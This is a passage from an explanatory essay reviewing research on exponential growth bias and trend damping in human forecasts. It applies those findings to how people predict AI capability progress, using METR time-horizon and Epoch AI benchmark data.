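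They also showed 27 students pairs of curves on a graph, one accelerating towards the margin and the other slowing down, and asked which would reach it first. Both curves in each pair would arrive at the same moment, but the students chose the slowing curve in 67% of the judgments. Where the drawing stopped, that curve had already covered most of the distance, while the accelerating one still had most of it to go.

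People are fairly good at picturing growth that slows down. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to predict how a beginner would improve at a computer game of tossing lollipops at a target. Most predicted fast early gains followed by a plateau, which is how real players improved, although participants expected slower learning than actually occurred. Someone who thinks of AI as a similar kind of learner might expect it to plateau too. That expectation may turn out to be a mistaken analogy or a reasonable guess about limits, but it doesn't come from failing to compound growth.

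### How far to trust the early experiments

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, re-examined a much-cited early study and found it seriously flawed because the researchers had themselves underestimated exponential dynamics. Other researchers have still supported its conclusion that people underestimate exponential growth, using different tasks, larger samples and payments for accuracy. The direction of the bias is therefore well established, but exact early estimates such as 0.20 and 0.04 are less reliable.

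Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would go on uninhibited, so a low answer was wrong by definition. People forecasting AI have no such assurance. In most real cases, something eventually limits growth, and Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that an S-curve may then describe the long run better. A low forecast of AI shows exponential growth bias only if the person expects the trend to continue and still gives too low a number.

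### When people know the growth rate

Economists usually tell participants the growth rate, which removes the problem of reading it from data. Levy and Tasoff found that many people still get the answer wrong, and proposed a model with a single parameter. They imagine a saver who believes that only part of the interest earns further interest, while the rest sits under the mattress. At an interest rate of i per period for T periods, the saver expects each dollar to become:

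perceived growth = (1 + a·i)^T + (1 − a)·i·T

The parameter a measures accuracy. With a = 1 the second term disappears, leaving the correct (1 + i)^T. With a = 0 the formula reduces to 1 + i·T, or simple interest, which grows in a straight line. A quantity that doubles every period has i = 1:

| Number of doublings | Correct (a = 1) | Half-accurate (a = 0.5) | Linear (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
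| 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | about 7.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 256 | about 30 | 9 |

All three give the same result after one period because nothing has compounded yet. Levy and Tasoff count this as an advantage over Wagenaar's model, in which people make errors from the first step. Unlike Wagenaar's, their model also includes complete neglect of compounding as a special case. Over many periods the first term dominates, so someone with a = 0.5 expects growth of about 50% per period instead of 100%, and a doubling time 1.7 times as long.

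A time horizon of 1 hour also takes four doublings to reach 16 hours, which is two years if it doubles every six months. Someone who knows the doubling time but doesn't compound would add 1 hour every six months and expect 5 hours after two years. The forecaster in the first section expected only 3 hours, because they kept adding the last gain of 30 minutes. Knowing the doubling time could therefore bring a forecast somewhat closer to the truth, even for someone who only adds.

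How much people underestimate growth also depends on the period used to state the rate, because a shorter period leaves more compounding to neglect. Doubling every six months is the same as growing by about 12.2% a month, but a person who adds 12.2% of the starting value each month for 24 months arrives at 3.9 hours, rather than the 5 hours they would get by adding the full starting value every six months.

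To estimate a, Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of the US population quiz-like financial questions and paid for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use calculators or ask friends. Even so, the median a was 0.53, and 96% of participants had an a below 1. About a third had an a of zero, meaning they treated compound interest as simple interest. At the median value, a person would expect four doublings to multiply a quantity by about 7.4.

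The estimate may not carry over to AI, since financial questions often involve much slower growth. In one of Levy and Tasoff's examples, a dollar at 9% interest becomes $2.37 after ten periods, and someone who ignores compounding (a = 0) expects $1.90. That is 20% too low, but the same person's answer for four doublings would be 69% too low. Faster growth also seems to mislead more people. In an experiment on infections, Schonger and Sele found that 65% of participants underestimated growth of 9% a day and 90% underestimated growth of 26% a day.

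### Savings and debt

The bias also appears to affect people's decisions about their own money. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied it using a question about interest rates from the 1977 and 1983 editions of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US household survey. According to the summary in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016), people who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held less of their wealth in shares and had a lower net worth, but their long-term debt did not differ.

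Later surveys with better measures also found that people who underestimate exponential growth have less saved. In Levy and Tasoff's representative sample, people who compounded correctly (a = 1) had 62% more savings than people who treated growth as linear (a = 0), after controlling for income, education, age and other factors. Goda and colleagues found a difference of about 40%, or about $50,000, in savings at retirement age. These are correlations, and people who compound correctly may also be more careful with money in other ways.

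A change in US law provides stronger evidence that the misperception itself costs borrowers money. Stango and Zinman found that before lenders had to disclose the annual percentage rate, borrowers who made larger errors paid higher rates on personal loans, and that mandatory disclosure narrowed the gap. Borrowers have good reason to get the sums right, but many still paid too much until lenders showed them the rate. Most non-experts lose nothing directly if their AI forecasts are wrong, so they have even less reason to check them.

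### Confidence in wrong answers

People could make up for the bias by asking for help, if they knew they needed it. Levy and Tasoff tested this with 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California. The students worked without calculators and answered 32 questions about growing assets, and one randomly chosen question determined their pay. An exact answer earned $25, and an answer wrong by half or more earned nothing. For each question, the students also stated how much they would pay for the correct answer.

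Students without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth $13.67 to them. They offered only $5.70 for it, which implies that they expected to earn about $19.30 without it, the payment for an answer about 24% off. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident. Students with a lower *a* tended to be more overconfident, so those who most needed help tended to undervalue it most.

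This overconfidence about one's own performance may have little to do with exponential growth itself. Levy and Tasoff point out that people tend to overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones, and these questions were hard. Whatever the cause, the students had no sense that their answers were far off. Someone who extrapolates AI progress the same way would feel little need to consult a chart or an expert.

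### Adding, anchoring or having no method

The idea that people add where they should multiply accounts for the third of Americans with an a of zero. People even seem to see past growth as linear. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. But addition alone can't explain why students expected less growth when they saw more figures, or why they never predicted that a rapidly falling series would go below zero.

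Anchoring on early values explains those results better. Timmers and Wagenaar compare extrapolation to a task by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much better than 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 8. Both products equal 40,320, but after three numbers, someone who starts from 8 has reached 336, while someone who starts from 1 has reached only 6. A rising series resembles the second case, because the early numbers are small and most of the growth comes at the end. Anchoring is a less convincing explanation when people are told only a growth rate, since they see no early values that could mislead them about the pace.

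Many people may not know how to calculate exponential growth. Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to be the only obstacle, because smaller steps and tools have not helped much. When Wagenaar and Sagaria had people extrapolate one year at a time, their answers did not improve, because they applied the same low factor at each step. Wagenaar and Timmers took this as evidence that people understand that growth multiplies but misjudge by how much. Levy and Tasoff told students the growth rate and gave some of them a spreadsheet. The students had been willing to pay an average of $4.59 for the spreadsheet, but it did not significantly improve their answers, perhaps because they did not know what to enter.

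*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) varied the complexity of its tasks to separate arithmetic difficulty from conceptual difficulty. The amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was hardly related to how much it helped them. The researchers conclude that people don't understand how the two kinds of difficulty combine to produce their errors. So a person can blame a bad forecast on poor mental arithmetic when the real mistake was treating the growth as additive.

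Each explanation therefore seems to fit a different situation. People who see a series of results tend to misjudge the growth factor, so using a calculator to compound it would still give them the wrong answer. People who are told a growth rate have the right factor, but many add the same amount each period instead of compounding. Most non-experts who follow AI through headlines are worse off than either group because they have neither a regular series nor a stated rate.

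### Education and experience

General education seems to offer little protection against exponential growth bias. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between the degree of bias and either education or age in their representative sample. Schonger and Sele found the bias in a highly educated group who knew about it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), a protocol for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

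In the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues, people who knew more mathematics underestimated noisy exponential curves less. This is compatible with Levy and Tasoff's result, because years of schooling are a crude measure of mathematical skill, and many educated people never use exponential functions after leaving school. Judging a scatterplot also differs from answering a question about savings, so mathematical knowledge may help more with one than the other.

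Experience with growing quantities seems to raise people's forecasts without improving their sense of growth. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's results, it mainly raised w, the willingness to give large numbers, and not s, the sensitivity to the growth rate. An experienced person would thus give higher forecasts for both slow and fast growth, which helps when growth is fast but can lead to overestimates when it is slow. Levy and Tasoff also found no sign of learning during a short experiment in which people managed a simulated lifetime of income and spending. Many spent too much early on and went bankrupt.

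People underestimate exponential growth even when they have heard a lot about it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues (2021) tested 122 people during the coronavirus epidemic, when the subject was constantly in the news, and they still greatly underestimated the growth of an epidemic from ordinary charts. Similarly, a legislator who has heard that AI progress is exponential may still expect far too little from four doublings. Calculating 2, 4, 8, 16 takes a few seconds, but the legislator has to know the doubling time and realise that they should calculate rather than rely on intuition.

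## Why do people flatten trends they can see on a chart?

People often underestimate growth even when it doesn't compound. If a chart shows sales rising by the same amount every month, many people expect them to rise a little less over the next few months, and they expect too little decline when a series is falling. In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested three explanations for this trend damping in online experiments with invented sales and profit figures. Their findings may not carry over to AI.

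### Anchoring, context or adaptation

Most psychologists had explained damping as the result of anchoring on the last point of the chart. If sales stand at 350 and rise by 6 a month, the trend reaches 398 after eight months, but someone who starts from 350 and adds only three-quarters of the increase will say 386.

Researchers may also have created the effect themselves. In a typical experiment, people forecast many series in one sitting, some rising and some falling. If they can't tell exactly how steep a noisy series is, they may lean towards the average of the trends they have met:

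forecast trend = w × trend on this chart + (1 − w) × average trend in the experiment

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and should be lower for noisier charts. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it would mean that damping results from the mix of charts the researchers happened to choose.

The third explanation, adaptation, is that people have learned outside the laboratory that growth usually slows, so they expect it to slow before the chart shows any sign of it. Animal populations outgrow their food supply, and new technologies run out of new buyers. Harvey and Reimers list many quantities that follow S-curves, including tumours, energy consumption and charitable donations after disasters.

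Shallow trends help distinguish these explanations. Someone who adjusts too little from the last point will fall short of the trend line, however shallow it is. If people instead adjust their forecasts towards a typical trend, whether from the experiment or from ordinary life, they should overshoot any shallower trend. Harvey and Reimers called this overshooting anti-damping, and no one had yet demonstrated it.

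### The three experiments

The first experiment produced 793 sets of data from people who had found it on the web. They played the part of a company adviser and saw 20 charts, each with 50 past sales figures. On each chart they marked the next eight figures, and then saw the true values and a score. The curves followed a power law, with random noise added:

height in pixels = 50 + 300 × (x ÷ 50)^k

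Here x is the number of the sales period, and k sets the shape of the curve. Growth slows if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and speeds up if k is above 1. Without the noise, every curve ends at 350 in period 50. Even the accelerating curves are gentler than exponential growth. With k = 2, the height above 50 quadruples between periods 25 and 50, but takes until period 100 to quadruple again.

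Participants in the "low context" saw mostly slow or slowing growth, while those in the "high context" saw only accelerating growth. Both groups saw the curves with k = 1.5 and k = 2, so the researchers could compare their forecasts of the same curves. The correct rises below follow from the formula.

| k | Correct rise over eight periods | Forecasts in the low context | Forecasts in the high context |
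|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 pixels | too high | not shown |
| 0.4 | 18 pixels | too high | not shown |
| 1 | 48 pixels | no consistent error | not shown |
| 1.25 | 61 pixels | not shown | too high with little noise, no clear error with more |
| 1.5 | 75 pixels | too low | too low, but by less |
| 1.75 | 89 pixels | not shown | too low |
| 2 | 104 pixels | too low | too low, but by less |
| 2.25 | 119 pixels | not shown | too low |

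Anchoring does not easily explain the top two rows. With k = 0.2, a person who adjusts too little from the last point should mark a rise of less than 9 pixels, but the average participant marked more. A theory of anchoring could allow for excessive adjustment too, but then it would no longer predict which error people will make.

People who continued every curve in a straight line would produce much the same pattern, because a straight line overshoots a slowing curve and undershoots an accelerating one. Harvey and Reimers ruled out this explanation in their second experiment by using only straight lines. They paid 299 British participants and offered bonuses for accuracy. One group saw five shallower lines and the other saw five steeper ones, with two lines in common. The table shows the two shallowest and the two steepest lines, with slopes in pixels per period.

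| Slope of the line | Average forecast, little noise | Average forecast, more noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 5.4 | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | 5.42 | 4.89 |

Participants made shallow lines too steep and steep lines too shallow, and these errors were mostly larger when the chart was noisier. The opposite errors can cancel out, which may be why Ciccione and colleagues found little bias when people extended straight trends.

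The other charts participants saw clearly affected their forecasts. On noisy charts, they continued a line with a slope of 3.8 at 3.15 when the other lines were shallower, and at 3.90 when most of the others were steeper. In the shallow group, where the average slope was 2.2, the weighted-average formula fits well with w = 0.6. It gives 1.24 for the shallowest line and 3.16 for the steepest, close to the actual forecasts of 1.20 and 3.15. But no single weight fits the steep group. With w = 0.6, the formula gives 5.6 for the steepest line, well above the actual forecast of 4.89, so the other charts can't be the whole explanation.

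In the third experiment, 1,265 people each saw only one chart, so they had no other charts to average it with. They still damped straight and accelerating trends, apparently at least as much as people in the first experiment did. Seeing a mix of charts is therefore not the only cause of damping.

In the single-chart experiment, participants also made forecasts that were too high when a series was slowing. But among the 450 people who saw such a series, this result is significant only when the researchers remove enough of the extreme answers. A habit of continuing curves in a straight line could also explain it.

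Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the growth rates they usually see, both in the experiment and outside it. Anchoring and context together would explain the results almost as well. Anchoring could cause the damping on single charts, and seeing other charts could cause the anti-damping in the first two experiments. Only the fragile result contradicts this explanation. The starting point does seem to influence forecasts somewhat. Theochari (2013), in *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience*, found that people forecast more accurately when they estimated the most distant point first.

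The best separate evidence for adaptation comes from a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, which Harvey and Reimers describe. Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from tables in which prices rose exponentially. Both groups underestimated the growth, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, underestimated it much less. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits adaptation.

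If adaptation is the right explanation, people will flatten AI trends because hardly anything else they follow grows as fast. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and salaries and house prices almost never grow that quickly. Context may matter too. LEAP's participants forecast five or six quantities in each survey, and the slower-moving ones could lower their forecasts for AI. It is unclear whether people's experience of growth in one field affects their forecasts in another. Harvey and Reimers proposed testing this by showing people steep or shallow trends, from the same field or a different one, before they make their forecasts.

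The label on the chart had a smaller effect. People forecast slightly higher values for a series labelled "profit" than for the same kind of series labelled "loss". They may have been optimistic, or expected managers to act to reduce losses. Forecasts of AI could therefore depend partly on whether people see its progress as good news or as a problem that someone will stop.

### Reading too much into the latest result

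People sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a passing fluctuation as lasting. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, studied this with series that had no trend:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

The number ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0, the current value contains no information about the next one, and the best forecast is the long-run average, which was zero. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the current value. Participants saw 40 past values, then made forecasts for another 40 rounds, seeing a new value in each. The researchers measured how strongly the forecasts moved with the latest value, which gives the persistence people seemed to assume. The last two columns show what this means for the forecast after a value of 40.

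| Actual persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Correct forecast | Forecast implied by people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 | about 1 | 40 | about 40 |

People overreacted to the latest value most when it mattered least, and they overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. MIT students who understood this kind of series made the same error. The error shrank when participants had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Clicking gave them no information about the rule behind the series, so the error seems to come partly from attention. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, the latest value comes to mind most easily, and using older ones takes effort.

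People also miss slow reversals. The appendix to *What Goes Up Must Come Down?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 98 students, mostly from Harvard. In each data series, the effect of a shock grew to about 1.5 times its original size and then fell to about 0.5 times. This took 10 days in the fast version and 50 in the slow one. Students noticed the reversal more readily in the fast version, although all of them could plot up to 100,000 days of past data.

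Damping and overreaction can both come from always staying close to the last figure. This habit makes forecasts too low when a series is climbing steeply, and too extreme when it fluctuates around a stable average. We should therefore expect people to damp growth that is steep and steady, and to overreact when the latest change is mostly noise.

People can both damp the long-run trend in AI progress and overreact to short-term changes in its pace. The best score so far on a benchmark can only rise, so people who look at the record over several years are likely to damp it. The gap between one record and the next is much more erratic. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's data, the highest score rose by only 0.3 points between 7 August and 7 October 2025, and then by almost 5 points by 11 December. Progress seemed to have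 nearly stopped by October, but over the next two months its pace was equivalent to about 27 points a year, almost twice the longer-run trend. Someone who overreacts to such changes may keep revising their view of the pace and still underestimate how far AI will get in five years.

### When damping improves a forecast

Harvey and Reimers counted damping as an error because they had programmed the trends in their experiments to continue, but participants could not know that. In the single-chart experiment, the researchers even told participants that the series reflected real business trends, and some damping usually makes forecasts of real trends more accurate.

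Statisticians have tested this on large collections of data. Exponential smoothing is a forecasting method that estimates the current level and trend of a series, giving more weight to recent figures. In the ordinary version, the trend continues unchanged. The damped version shrinks it by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1, in each period:

forecast after h periods = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × current trend

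In the sales example, with a level of 350 and a trend of 6 a month, damping with φ = 0.9 lowers the eight-month forecast from 398 to 381, and the forecast eventually levels off at 404. In 1985 Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie compared forecasts with and without damping on 1,001 real series and found that damping made the longer-range forecasts more accurate. A later competition with 3,003 series confirmed this. Damping should be stronger when a series is noisy or its trend erratic, and in experiments people do damp more in those cases. Since damping is good practice for most series, it may be one reason superforecasters, too, have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

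But sensible damping is much milder than the errors described so far. We can return to the time horizon of 1 hour that has been doubling every six months and apply the damping to the number of doublings, using illustrative values of φ.

| Forecast | Doublings in two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 4 | 16 hours |
| φ = 0.9 | 3.1 | 8.5 hours |
| φ = 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 hours |
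| Adding 30 minutes every six months | 1.6 | 3 hours |

A damped forecast would need a φ of about 0.66 to end at 3 hours, which means growth would shrink by about a third every half-year. On that path the time horizon would never reach 4 hours. A person who expects AI progress to slow down somewhat can reasonably forecast 8 hours, but forecasting 3 hours means expecting an almost immediate slowdown.

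Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues rightly expected a beginner at a simple game to plateau. That expectation is a poor guide to AI records, because a chart of AI records tracks a succession of different models, often trained with new methods.

### When will the curve bend?

The best argument for damping is that nearly all growth ends as an S-curve. But a forecaster also needs to know when it will level off, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about that. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth slows as the quantity y approaches a ceiling K:

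growth rate = r × (1 − y ÷ K)

Suppose the time horizon is 1 hour. With a ceiling of 100 hours, it grows at 99% of the rate it would have without a ceiling, and with a ceiling of 10,000 hours, at 99.99%. No one could measure that difference with existing data. Yet if the doubling time starts at six months, growth would stop accelerating after about three years with the lower ceiling and after more than six with the higher one. This inflection point comes at half the ceiling.

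In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They dated the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, to 6 June 2025. The S-curve fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, it has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. They acknowledge that the two errors are therefore not directly comparable, and that the data alone cannot rule out either curve.

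Later measurements contradict that date. If the curve had bent in June 2025, each gain in hours after that should have been smaller. Instead, the longest measured time horizon rose from about 5 hours in January 2026 to about 12 hours for a model released in February. An educational page by Globaia puts METR's figure for April at roughly 17 hours. Measurements at that length are imprecise, but the trend is far from a plateau.

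Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which one S-curve takes over from another. It concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering:

time horizon = a × base ability × (1 + b × reasoning ability)

Here a and b are constants, and each ability follows its own S-curve. Because the abilities multiply, total growth can look exponential as long as a new ability takes off when an older one levels off. They estimate that base ability passed its bend in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The second date can't be checked against METR's chart, which, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

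This model also shows why a correct argument about limits can still lead to a bad forecast. In 2024, someone could have correctly predicted that larger models alone would soon bring diminishing returns, but this didn't mean that AI progress was about to slow, because another source of progress was already appearing. People can list the limits of a method they know more easily than they can imagine its successor. However, the next successor is not guaranteed to arrive in time, and if it is late, growth will flatten until it arrives.

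### Progress sped up after 2024

So far, progress has sped up with the successor, reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record for each of four capability measures, then checked how well they predicted the later part. It found that progress had clearly accelerated on three measures, including the time horizon. Two separate straight lines fitted those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Because the time horizon was plotted on a logarithmic scale, a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

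The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. AI systems get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

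By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier, non-reasoning models. If the older trend had continued, the best score would have reached about 144 by 9 June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162. A forecaster who extended the old trend without flattening it would therefore have been about 18 points too low, or three years of progress at the old pace, and flattening it would have made the error larger.

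The size of the acceleration depends on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90% on the index from April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon from October 2024. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI gives the index increase as a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The index has no natural unit. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ because modelling choices determine how large an improvement one point represents. The time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time, and its smaller increase is probably safer to quote.

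Past acceleration doesn't rule out a future slowdown, and a slowdown is hard to spot early on a chart. Between 9 June and 13 August 2026, no new model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5. By the end of that period the record was 2 points below the trend line, or about seven weeks of progress, but still inside the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall. A similar lull in 2025 had ended with a jump of almost 5 points, so nine weeks of data weren't enough to distinguish a real plateau from another lull.

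## Does the bias appear when the subject is AI?

Few experiments bear on whether exponential growth bias affects forecasts of AI, and none has shown that the bias makes those forecasts too low. Most come from Nathan Meikle, then a doctoral student in business at the University of Utah, who ran six studies on Americans' judgments of AI and exponential growth. In *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), he predicted that people would underestimate AI because of both exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim partly by whether one wants it to be true.

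Six years later Meikle published a short paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, with Bryan Bonner, who had chaired the dissertation committee. *Unaware and Unaccepting* has almost the same title as the dissertation but reports only two experiments, with several hundred participants. According to the University of Kansas announcement *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Study 4 of the dissertation had tested the same idea. But at least part of the paper was new, because the announcement quotes a question that is not in the dissertation, about how positive people feel when they imagine AI matching human intelligence in 20 years. The announcement gives no effect sizes, and the figures below all come from the dissertation.

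The announcement also contains an error about compounding. It puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Meikle recruited the participants for all six studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 10 to 30 cents each. About six in ten were women. The samples don't represent the US population, and such small payments gave participants little reason to think hard.

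### Twelve tasks in 2017

In Study 1, Meikle asked 213 people on 19 September 2017 when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or when they had already done it. People could answer with a year or "never".

| Task | Median answer | Answered "never" | Had AI done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2020 | 10% | Yes, 2015 |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 15% | Yes, 2016 |
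| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 7% | Yes, 2017 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 5% | Yes, 2017 |
| Translate as well as a human | 2025 | 15% | Debatable |
| Make music that passes for human | 2030 | 30% | Debatable |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | 2030 | 15% | Debatable |
| Write news articles that pass for human | 2030 | 29% | Debatable |
| Host a game show | 2030 | 26% | No |
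| Organise a fundraiser | 2050 | 41% | No |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Never | 52% | No |
| Found a religion | Never | 73% | No |

Typical participants expected to wait 3 to 13 years for things AI had already done. Meikle concluded that people underestimate current AI, and for the first four tasks they clearly did. But the median answer was a future year for ten tasks and "never" for the other two. Some participants may just have assumed that AI hadn't done any of the tasks yet, because the researcher asked when it would. Still, participants put most of the finished tasks earlier than the unfinished ones.

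The study also provides little evidence about extrapolation. An AI system called Libratus beat four professional poker players in 2017, and a participant who answered 2020 had probably not heard about it. Someone who projects compound growth perfectly can still be wrong in this way about what AI can already do.

Whether AI had "done" a task is also debatable. The dissertation's evidence on cancer is a television report about IBM's Watson system, which suggested the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases. Someone who answered 2030 may have been thinking of a tool that hospitals everywhere could rely on.

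### Lay people and experts

If people underestimate AI progress, they should expect human-level AI later than experts do. Study 2 tested this with 388 people, who each answered one of two questions that other researchers had put to AI experts. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other was about passing a one-hour Turing test, which a computer does if a questioner can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI achieving this.

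| Chance | Machine intelligence: lay people | Machine intelligence: experts | Turing test: lay people | Turing test: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 | 2050 | 2075 |

Contrary to the hypothesis, lay people never gave a later date than the experts and usually gave an earlier one. On machine intelligence, the difference at 50% may be even smaller than it looks, because elsewhere in the dissertation Meikle gives the experts' answer as a range, 2040 to 2050, and the lay median is at the early end of that range. Meikle had only the experts' medians, so could not test whether any of the differences were larger than chance would produce.

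The expert figures were also old and came from few people. The Turing test dates came from 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks. They expected to wait 31 years for an even chance of AI passing the test, while the lay participants of 2017 expected to wait 13. The other expert survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, received responses from 170 of the 550 people invited. Müller and Bostrom ran it partly because earlier polls had asked small, specific groups.

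Meikle acknowledged that a forecast can agree with experts and still be wrong. Experts may dwell on the technical obstacles they know, or hope that their own work will succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a team of forecasters with a particular interest in AI whose later estimates put AGI considerably earlier than their 2022 estimates did. Lay people and experts in Study 2 could both have predicted dates that were too late, with lay people closer to the truth.

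Other surveys of non-experts have found very different timelines. In Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, a nationally representative 2023 survey, the median American expected AI to have "general intelligence" in two years and to reach human level in five. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes. Only 28.4% expected AGI at all, and they typically thought it was more than 20 years away. The public members of the LEAP panel predicted that AI would not complete 8-hour software tasks until as late as 2037.

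### Underrating AI and expecting it soon

Someone can underrate today's AI and still expect human-level AI too early if they also set the target too low. Suppose that AI doubles in ability every year, that it is now at level 8 on some scale, and that doing most jobs requires level 64. It will get there in three years. A person who thinks AI is only at level 4, but that level 16 is enough, will say two years. Underrating current AI adds a year to their forecast, but setting the target too low subtracts two.

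The term "human-level" makes the second mistake more likely, because people can easily imagine a machine that talks like a person but struggle to list everything an accountant does in a month. A concrete question, such as whether AI can scan a contract for errors, leaves them less to imagine. Epoch AI describes a related mismatch among forecasters. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but someone who thinks benchmarks are a bad measure of human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and human-level AI to take decades.

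Part of the contradiction may come from the questions. In Study 1, participants could say that they thought a task was impossible, and 73% did so for founding a religion. The instructions for Study 2 asked participants to name three years and did not offer "never" as an answer. A sceptic had to name a year or leave the question blank, and either response could make the median earlier. The two studies also had separate samples, so Meikle did not show that the same people underrated AI and expected it soon.

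### Self-driving cars

In one informal comparison, lay people have so far done better than an expert. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell answered 2025 or 2030, and thought most experts would be more optimistic. In a pilot study, Meikle asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk the same question, and their median answer was 2055. The dissertation presents the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon the cars arrived.

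The earlier of Russell's dates has passed, and the later one looks unachievable. Even LEAP's experts expected driverless vehicles to provide only 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and ride-hailing is a small part of all driving. It is too early to judge the 2055 forecast, but it has held up better than the forecast of 2025 to 2030.

The question concerns adoption as much as ability. Before self-driving cars can cover 90% of miles, regulators have to approve them, and households have to replace or stop using most of the cars they own. A person who expects that to take decades isn't underestimating AI. Meikle's argument for an early date considered only ability. He wrote that a car 34% as capable as a human driver is only one tripling away from human level. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a scale for measuring a car's ability as a percentage of a driver's, and nobody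 has measured how quickly that ability triples.

### A dollar in the bank

Study 3 provides the dissertation's direct evidence of exponential growth bias, but it did not involve AI. Meikle asked 455 people to imagine a bank deposit of $1 and guess its value after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator. Each person saw one of six growth rates. The correct values below follow from those rates.

| Growth per year | Correct value after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct value after 40 years | Guessed too low |
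|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 sextillion | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 99% | $13 nonillion | 95% |

More people guessed too low as growth rose from 10% to 50%, and above 50% nearly everyone did. Meikle measured the errors in dollars, which exaggerates the effect of the growth rate, because a guess can't be too low by more than the right answer. But the errors also grew in relative terms. At 50% for 40 years everyone was too low, so the median error of $11,057,197 implies a median guess of about $135, which is what a dollar would reach growing at 13% a year. Adding 50 cents every year would give only $21, so the typical participant allowed for some compounding, but far too little.

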